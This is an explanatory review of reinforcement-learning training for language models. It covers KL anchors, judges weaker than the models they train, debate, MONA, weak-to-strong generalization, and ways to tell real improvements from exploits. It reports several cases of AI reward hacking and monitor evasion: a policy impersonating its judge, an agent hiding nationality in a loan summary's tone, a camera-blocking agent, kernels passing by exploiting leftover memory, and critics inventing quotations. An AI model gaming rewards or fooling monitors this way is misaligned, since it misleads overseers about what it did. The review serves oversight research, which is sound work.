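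q(step) ∝ q_base(step) · exp( v(step)/λ )

Here q_base is the starting model's probability for the step, and v is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. Two equally valid steps keep their original relative probabilities, as equally rewarded replies do in the first section, so the penalty prevents one from displacing the other.

But v can't exceed 1, so a good step can gain at most a factor of exp(1/λ) over a useless one. Suppose the starting model gives the only valid step a probability of 1% and an invalid step the other 99%. These are the results for different penalties:

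| λ | Probability of the valid step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on a very small language model that had to find paths among 100 points. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but came to produce only one path for each. As it lost variety, its accuracy on new problems began to fall. With a penalty, it kept several paths for each problem, but its accuracy stopped improving sooner. They conclude that a penalty helps when the starting model is already good and hinders when it is weak.

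Experiments on larger models have given conflicting results on whether the penalty helps. Yue and colleagues tried a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Accuracy with one attempt was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower, even though preserving variety should raise it. Liu and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.0001 kept the model's output more varied and made training more stable. They suggest that removing the penalty suits models that have had no training after pretraining, whereas their own model could already write coherent reasoning. Differences between the starting models may therefore explain some of the conflict.

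Penalties this small should hardly affect where training ends up. With β at 0.001, a correct answer that starts out a million times less likely than a wrong one needs a reward only 0.014 higher to become equally likely, and a pass-or-fail reward makes the difference 1. The penalties' effects probably come from changing the course of training, including which answers the model samples. The penalty that lowered accuracy in *PrAg-PO* was at least 40 times as strong.

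Liu and colleagues still found that a fixed reference became a problem in long training runs. As the model moved away from it, the penalty took up a growing part of the objective and updates became smaller. They therefore reset the reference to a recent copy of the model whenever progress stalled or performance fell. If training reached its optimum before each reset, two stages with the same β would give

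π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref · exp(2r/β)

This is the optimum for a single stage with half the penalty. Each further stage weakens the original anchor again, although the model never has to move far from its latest reference.

The average single-attempt score of the model trained this way, which Wu and colleagues call ProRL, rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains don't show whether it can solve anything its starting model couldn't, and some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format. It is hard to tell how much the resets contributed, because each one also cleared the optimiser's memory of recent updates, and the researchers often changed the data, the rewards or the number of samples at the same time. One reset did restore programming performance after a sharp drop.

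d'Aliberti and colleagues preserve variety without relying on the starting model. For each training problem, they store one correct example of every distinct solution the model has found, then train on all of them equally. A solution that has appeared once gets as much of this practice as one that has appeared a thousand times. In tests on three small models, this improved both accuracy and the variety of correct answers. It can't help with a solution that the model has never found, but it makes a rare discovery less likely to disappear, and it doesn't penalise the model for moving away from its original habits.

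### From small models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's long training run took about 16,000 GPU-hours, which is small by the standards of leading companies. In Wu and colleagues' results, the 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer questions than ProRL did, but they also had fewer to gain, because their starting models already solved nearly every mathematics problem outside the Minerva benchmark. The other mathematics benchmarks therefore can't reveal much about whether training lets a model solve new problems.

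d'Aliberti and colleagues found that narrowness persists in much stronger systems. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 graph-colouring problems and sampled eight answers to each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with hundreds of possible solutions, 512 attempts found between one and four. The six other frontier models they tested, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, also concentrated on a few solutions. Different models tended to settle on different ones, so combining answers from two models covered more solutions than using either alone.

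These tests covered only the finished systems, so they can't show how much of the narrowness came from reinforcement learning. A system that repeatedly gives the same correct answer may also still be able to solve new problems. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so the limits measured in small models don't apply to frontier systems in the same way. But the proofs alone don't show whether the ability came from pretraining, from reinforcement learning or from a very large number of attempts. To separate these explanations, a company could give the same unsolved problems and the same number of attempts to versions of a frontier model from before and after reinforcement learning, then verify the results with a proof checker.

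## Judges weaker than the system they train

A proof checker can confirm a proof that uses a method no mathematician has tried, but most work has no such check. If a model writes an unusual research plan or finds a clearer way to explain a diagnosis, training will reinforce it only if the overseer (the person or model whose judgement supplies the training signal) recognises the improvement. Research on scalable oversight studies how to keep the training signal reliable when the overseer is less capable than the system.

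### The double error

A weak judge may reject a better answer because it can't follow it, and approve a worse one because it is persuasive. Suppose a judge approves an ordinary answer 80% of the time, a better but unfamiliar one 60% of the time, and a persuasive wrong one 95% of the time. If the approval rate is the reward, the formula for π* gives the change in each answer's probability, relative to the ordinary answer:

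| | Approval | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better but unfamiliar | 60% | × 0.37 | × 0.14 | × 0.02 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 95% | × 2.1 | × 4.5 | × 20 |

Weakening the anchor would make the better answer more common if the reward were accurate. Here it makes the better answer rarer and the wrong one more common. The judge causes this loss, and the anchor slows it.

*SLMJury* (2026) found that small language models used as judges both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. For the three best judges, roughly 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as right. On competition mathematics, the judges sometimes rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations, and a new method might well use either.

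Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider wrongful approval the more serious error, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. That priority is reasonable for preventing exploits, but under GRPO, described in the previous section, training also makes a rejected answer less likely. If a judge approves 12 of 16 answers and rejects the best one, that answer gets an advantage of −1.73.

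### Approval without correctness

Training against a judge can make a model more persuasive instead of more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites Wen and colleagues, who showed that training on human feedback can encourage convincing answers with factual errors.

Kenton and colleagues observed something similar with an AI judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. During training, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another reviewer, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to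 500 and became more superficial.

People are also open to persuasion by AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human experts tried to change people's views on British policy questions. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

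The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had almost no sense of when a partner was giving them false information, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had lied. Most of the effect on opinions faded within 5 to 10 months, but this would not protect a training process that collects ratings straight after people read the answers. But the participants reported their opinions and had no reward for identifying a correct answer, so a careful rater might do better.

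Using models instead of people as judges introduces another bias. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but tended to favour their own output. That output may still fall short of good human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists graphic design and planning research projects among Epoch's tasks. Developers would most like an automatic judge for these kinds of work, but a judge that favours its own output could penalise an improvement for being different.

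### Letting the student disagree

A model does not necessarily inherit all of its overseer's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of a human overseer. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

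(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. These were the results for models from the GPT-4 family:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, described below |
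| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a series of models, each labelling examples for the next larger one |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, rarely over 20% | First training on the text of the answers, which added 10–20 points |

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so training on the labels only has to draw it out. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. But the results were worst for predicting preferences, which is what a reward model does.

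After long training, students began to copy the errors too. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point required the correct labels.

The confidence term rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term is also an anchor, because it keeps the student close to its existing predictions and so protects them from the supervisor's mistakes. It would protect wrong predictions equally well, so it should help only when the student is usually right where the two disagree. Consistent with this, the term slightly reduced performance for smaller students, which had less of an advantage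 over their supervisors.

Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may be easier than overseeing a superhuman system. The large models' pretraining data probably included human discussions of similar questions, but no human text will contain superhuman knowledge for a future model to learn from. The large models had also never been trained to imitate small models, whereas a future system trained extensively to predict people may copy a human overseer's errors much more easily. In one test that partly addressed the first concern, a model pretrained without labels still did much better than the older image classifier that supervised it.

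The study also did not use the reward models for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether they would stay reliable when a policy is trained to maximize their scores and may exploit their errors. Its ceiling is the large model's performance after ordinary training on correct labels, so recovering the whole gap would draw out an existing ability without showing that the model could find something new.

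Later theory supports the main result and its limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the student is limited mainly by the quality of the weak model and the choice of training objective, and it too warns against training for too long. It also proves that, when the task is to predict a quantity, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree, under certain assumptions.

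### Rewarding only plans the overseer can foresee

Another approach assumes that overseers will miss some exploits and removes the incentive to set them up. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that the distance that a KL penalty measures has no direct connection to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, restricts planning instead.

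Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the reward that follows:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

MONA gives the action credit only for its immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

r₁ + approval₁

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing what follows. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

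Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments designed to tempt an agent into an exploit that takes several steps:

| Task | What ordinary training learned | What MONA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem | To write code that scored lower in training but higher on separate, thorough tests |
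| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | To hide the nationality in the summary's tone | To decide without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | To block the camera with one block, then push both in | To push one block in |

In the loan task, nationality always predicted the correct decision by design, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to avoid the penalty by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

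The programming task shows why MONA prevents this. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, because the overseer checks only that each test is correct. The program then earns 0.95 for passing 95% of the easy tests, or 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough ones. Without discounting, ordinary training adds the two rewards, crediting the easy tests with 1.85 and the thorough ones with 1.5. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it does not push the agent towards easy tests. Both methods used the same feedback, and the overseer doesn't have to notice the exploit.

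MONA does not stop an exploit that needs only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answer to each test. The experiments were also quite artificial. The language models acted for only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

The drawback is that a good plan the overseer can't foresee gets no credit for its later success. Suppose the overseer correctly values a familiar action at 0.6. An unfamiliar action leads to a measured reward of 0.9, but the overseer expects only 0.3. After enough trials, an agent with ordinary training would learn to prefer the unfamiliar action, while an agent trained with MONA would keep choosing the familiar one. The MONA agent would make the same choice whether the 0.9 came from a good plan or an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues accept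 this, and say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for MONA to achieve.

MONA can still go beyond imitation. Suppose an action's approval is the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ideal MONA agent then earns at least as much measured reward as the expert, because it can choose a better next action than the expert would have. Overseers can also approve plans they could not have invented, since evaluating a plan is often easier than producing one.

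Overseers could approve more plans if they learned from results. Go experts came to understand Move 37 after the game, so they might have approved a similar move the next time. But the result of a Go game is reliable, and results in other tasks may not be. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the exploit returned. They think monitoring can still catch most problems in current systems, so they do not recommend MONA for them, but they argue that it may become necessary as systems become more capable.

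### Giving the judge a critic

Debate is meant to improve the judge's decisions. In the original 2018 proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge chooses between them, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Kenton and colleagues used a simpler version in the mathematics experiment above, where the same model learned to write solutions and to criticise them. If 6 of the judge's 8 votes favoured a solution, its writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

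| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of these problems by itself, so its own ability did not set the limit on training. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas it fell with the judge alone. This stability matters more than the extra two points, because designers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

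In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the writer of misreading the question. Letting the writer reply made the judge more reliable and recovered much of the lost accuracy.

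Critics seem better at exposing wrong answers than at getting judges to accept right ones. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether each answer was correct. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, it cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, but hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the correct answers. One learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but another, rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, improved only slowly.

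In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers. The judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and summarised its objection instead of verifying it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit in any pairing. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest testing whether a critic classifies answers better than the judge before relying on it.

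A critic can also help the system improve its answers directly. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that criticism from a weaker model helped a stronger one revise its work, even on competition mathematics, where the weaker model alone scored 40.0% and the stronger 71.7%. Poor criticism reduced the benefit. Elasky and colleagues summarise earlier studies which found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described flaws that did not exist.

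Two models can also settle their disagreements step by step before a judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate with two stronger ones. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreed account than to choose between skilled opponents. If both models make the same mistake, however, the judge may never see an objection to it.

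### People as debate judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, in experiments with 507 people. By design, about half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, did not help. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so judges were still often wrong after reading a debate.

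Taking a weighted vote of several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The same study found that when similar judges discussed their answers, members of a correct minority often gave up theirs, and did so more often than members of a mistaken minority adopted the right one. This happened even when the correct minority had been more confident. More diverse panels reversed the pattern. The problem matters for new ideas because the first judge to recognise an unfamiliar improvement will often be in the minority.

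Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway people despite an opponent's objections. The 369 participants read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

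Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the study measures how people respond to techniques chosen for their effect. It doesn't show how often debaters would discover such techniques in training. It also gave only one side the advantage. In training, both sides could learn the same tricks, and the effects might partly cancel out.

### From copying people to convincing them

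Better oversight can make a weak anchor safer without making it useful for finding improvements. Suppose a critic reduces the approval rate of the persuasive wrong answer, from the example at the start of this section, from 95% to 65%. With a weak anchor (β = 0.05), that answer becomes 20 times less likely relative to the ordinary one, instead of 20 times more likely. But if the judge still approves the better answer only 60% of the time, the better answer becomes about 55 times less likely. If the judge had help understanding the better answer and approved it 90% of the time, it would become about 7 times more likely.

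Elasky and colleagues' results mostly resemble the first change, in which a critic keeps the judge from approving bad answers but does little to stop it from rejecting good ones. The results support loosening an anchor meant to block persuasive errors, but they give less reason to expect that loosening it will produce better answers of an unfamiliar kind.

MONA lets a policy move far from human behaviour, provided that an overseer can see the point of each step. This allows more good behaviour than imitation does, because people can recognise many good ideas that they would never have had. But it still excludes some of the best ideas, and the excluded share may grow as systems improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four oversight games. In that study, debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the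 overseen system grew stronger.

Better oversight therefore reduces the need for an anchor where judges can reliably reject bad answers, and it moves the limit from what people have done to what overseers can understand with help. A judge's overall accuracy does not show where that new limit lies, because a judge that rejects every correct but unfamiliar answer can still score 99% if such answers make up 1% of the test.

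## How a training process could tell an improvement from an exploit

A training process may be unable to distinguish an improvement from an exploit, since both are unfamiliar and score unusually well. Programs that search for faster code or new mathematics have produced many of each, and people could usually tell them apart afterwards. The methods people used suggest what a training process would need to check before reinforcing a surprising success.

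### Fast code that skipped the work

A kernel is a small program for a graphics processor, and programmers write kernels for NVIDIA's processors in CUDA. A good kernel does the same calculation as ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, but in less time. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system that wrote kernels automatically. Language models proposed kernels, an automatic check rejected those with wrong outputs, and the best of the remaining kernels guided the next round of proposals. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times over PyTorch on 250 tasks, and up to 381 times for particular operations.

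Outside testers could not confirm the claimed speed-ups. Sakana then apologised in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, as well as other exploits in the tasks themselves.

KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used, had a weakness of this kind. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), KernelBench's evaluation code ran the correct reference program before the generated kernel. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that do nothing. If the evaluation code reads such a kernel's output from memory that still holds the reference program's answer, the kernel passes and runs in almost no time.

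Later in 2025, Sakana researchers ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with known loopholes. Some of the fake kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than PyTorch. Leaving out the tasks with loopholes also removes any real gains on them, so 1.49 is only a rough guide to the genuine improvement.

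A KL penalty would not have helped much to tell an improvement from an exploit, because a model trained on ordinary CUDA code would probably assign low probability both to a kernel that does nothing and to a brilliant kernel that uses an unusual method.

### Searching for mathematical objects

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop. A language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the basis for further changes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems. For most of them, each program was a search method that had a fixed time to improve the best object found so far. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the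 rest.

AlphaEvolve also exploited loose scoring, a behaviour that Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can check its value at only a finite number of points. If it checks every tenth of a unit, a function can pass while dipping below zero between those points. The search will tend to find such a function if breaking the rule improves the score.

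For some problems, the researchers went from a high score to a proof. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be. In one version of the problem, space has p³ points, where p is a prime number. AlphaEvolve had to write a single program that worked for many primes, and it found a construction of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this gives 53 of the 125 points, which a computer can confirm by counting. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof of the formula. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The four-dimensional version was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked that proof themselves.

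These improvements were real but close to existing work. Georgiev and colleagues found that the four-dimensional construction resembled a published one, although AlphaEvolve had not been given that paper. They describe the system as good at combining standard ideas in ways nobody had had time to try, but probably unsuited to problems that need deep new insights. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported further records, including better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network can be before it must contain certain patterns.

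### Hard to find and quick to check

A July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was much further from existing work. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first.

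The counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, is a map in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere. It sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the point (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can reverse it. Readers can check this by hand. The last of its three formulas, for example, is

2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the second point, this equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new blog, 2026), Terence Tao explains why brute force would probably never have found the counterexample. About 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, but a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Checking the counterexample was so much easier that Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz dated their machine-checked verification, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*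 (2026), the day of the announcement.

Nobody had to trust the model or know how improbable the map was under a reference policy. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) builds a benchmark on this "generator-verifier gap", using problems whose answers are hard to discover but easy for a program to check.

### Correct results that may not be worth having

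An exact check shows whether a result is correct, but not whether it is worth having. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made this objection to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warn that mass-producing true or false statements could stop new ideas from developing.

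Here, the number of solved problems is the proxy reward and understanding is the true reward. Solving a famous problem used to be good evidence of new insight, because people rarely solved one without it. If AI can produce correct proofs that nobody learns from, the proxy can rise while the true reward stays level or falls.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that understanding is what matters, but argues that its meaning has changed before, as mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for one person to absorb. Many people may need to work together to interpret an AI's proof, as they already do with some human proofs.

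The Jacobian counterexample gives each side some support. Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation for the formulas, which look like a miracle on their own. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The resulting cubic usually has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three starting points lead to the same result. That explanation came after the check, and Tao still has no fully satisfying reason for one step. A training process that rewarded only passing the check would have given the same reward whether or not an explanation followed.

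### Scores that training never used

Most tasks have no exact check, so designers have to combine less certain evidence. For example, they can score results with an evaluator that wasn't used in training, since the policy has had no chance to learn to exploit its mistakes.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole. The training reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. On a separate test without the loophole, the model's score peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse, but the separate test revealed it.

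*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses the same design on a larger scale. It compares thousands of agents' runs on a score the agents could optimise and on realistic tasks they could not access.

Separate tests are less useful when they resemble the original ones. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment they could easily exploit, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. They checked three ways of catching this against human review. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little.

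A separate evaluator also becomes less independent of training each time designers use it to choose between policies. If each exploit has a 5% chance of passing and the designers unknowingly test 50 unrelated exploits, the chance that at least one passes is 92%.

Designers can also keep the goal the same and change the environment. An improvement should still work after the change, but an exploit may not, because it often depends on an accidental detail of the test. KernelBench tested each kernel on only one input size, so a kernel could pass without working on other sizes. Lange and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways. On this benchmark, their system still found kernels up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch.

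This test can mistake an improvement for an exploit, or an exploit for an improvement. A kernel designed for one input size may be a real improvement for someone who only needs that size, yet look like an exploit when the size changes. A kernel that does nothing could pass at every size if the reference program always leaves the right answer in memory.

### Removing a flaw and looking for others

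To catch that empty kernel, designers have to change what it depends on. They could clear the memory, then run and score the kernel again. A genuine kernel would be as fast as before, but the empty one would fail.

*Steering RL Training* defines reward hacking similarly. In its programming tasks, a model could overwrite the function that tested its code. The study counts a solution as a hack if it passes the model's own version of the tests but fails the full original set. Only the suspected flaw changes between the two scores, so a large drop is strong evidence that the result depended on that flaw.

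Designers can repair a flaw only if they suspect it, and there may be others. Before Sakana announced its system, the system had reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. The researchers discarded those results, but they found its other exploits only later.

Adversarial probing looks for flaws that nobody has suspected. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* sampled three generated kernels for each of KernelBench's simplest tasks, then used the language model o3-mini to find possible faults and write a test for each fault. In one example, KernelBench had accepted a faulty kernel whose parallel parts could interfere with one another. Running a proposed test usually shows whether the fault is real, so a prober that proposes nonexistent faults wastes time but need not cause good work to fail.

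A prober's failure to find an exploit is evidence only about the attacks it tried. KataGo had played millions of games against itself before an adversary that was trained to beat it found the ring attack. Probing works best when the prober has plenty of resources and is rewarded for finding failures.

### Reading the record and waiting for results

A reviewer can also read the system's code, actions or written reasoning to see how it got its result. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this before comparing its own kernels with Sakana's public archive. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took Sakana's fastest kernel that had passed the correctness check and ran automatic detectors on it. If the detectors flagged it for gaming the task or merely calling PyTorch, the researchers moved on to the next fastest.

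Inspection can also show that a reassuring score is misleading. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. In one world, the hidden measure was whether an agent allowed itself to be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. It might well avoid the square in a world where it understood what the square did.

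Written reasoning is an incomplete record. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A reviewer relying on these rationales would have found nothing in the other 28%. The stated rationales could also mislead, because models often presented exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

Reviewers without expert knowledge make many mistakes too. Lange and colleagues tuned language models to predict whether a kernel would fail to compile (82% accuracy), misuse memory (80%) or give inaccurate numbers (73%). Each figure comes from a balanced set of only 30 kernels, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Unfamiliar methods are also the hardest to follow, so inspection is the test most likely to reject a good idea for being strange.

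The remaining option is to wait for real outcomes. A company could use a new kernel in its own systems and see whether its models still train properly at lower cost. Go professionals tested the programs' moves this way, by using them in games over several years. Outcomes are closer to the true reward than any quick test, but they arrive late and often have several causes. Some failures are too harmful to allow even once. An agent may also influence the outcome used to judge it, as the loan-summarising agent in the MONA experiments did. Delayed outcomes are therefore most useful for checking the other tests, by showing which results passed them but turned out badly.

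### How often a detector is wrong

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, give some of the most detailed error rates. They trained one model, the Hacker, to find answers that a fixed reward model overrated. A second network, the Auditor, learned to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activity, which contains more information than its final score. They then trained a new policy with the reward

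reward × Aᵞ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ determines how strongly doubt reduces the reward. With γ at 2, an answer with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps only 4%.

These were the results for a model with 8 billion parameters on programming problems whose tests it could game:

| Training method | Solutions that gamed the tests | Problems solved on separate tests |
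|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty reduced gaming but also real performance. The Auditor reduced gaming much more without reducing performance, but when the researchers raised γ too far, it also began to suppress genuine answers.

They also tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits with similarly high rewards. Across three kinds of exploit, it misclassified between 4.4% and 8.6% of each group. That sounds accurate, but exploits greatly outnumbered genuine answers among the policy's high scorers. The last column estimates what would remain if the Auditor made errors at the same rates on those answers:

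| Exploit | Genuine high scorers | Exploiting high scorers | Genuine share before screening | Genuine share after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's mistakes | 32 | 74 | 30% | Over 80% |
| Writing needlessly long answers | 10 | 109 | 8% | About 60% |
| Gaming code tests | 2 | 303 | 0.7% | About 10% |

The Auditor made its fewest errors overall on gamed code, yet nine out of ten solutions that it passed would still be exploits.

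The detector's accuracy also depended on the test. In another evaluation, it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit 82% of the time on average, whereas error rates as low as those above would imply at least 85%. When the researchers trained it on flattery or length and tested it on gamed code, or the reverse, the figure was only 55–62%, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector trained on known exploits may therefore miss new kinds.

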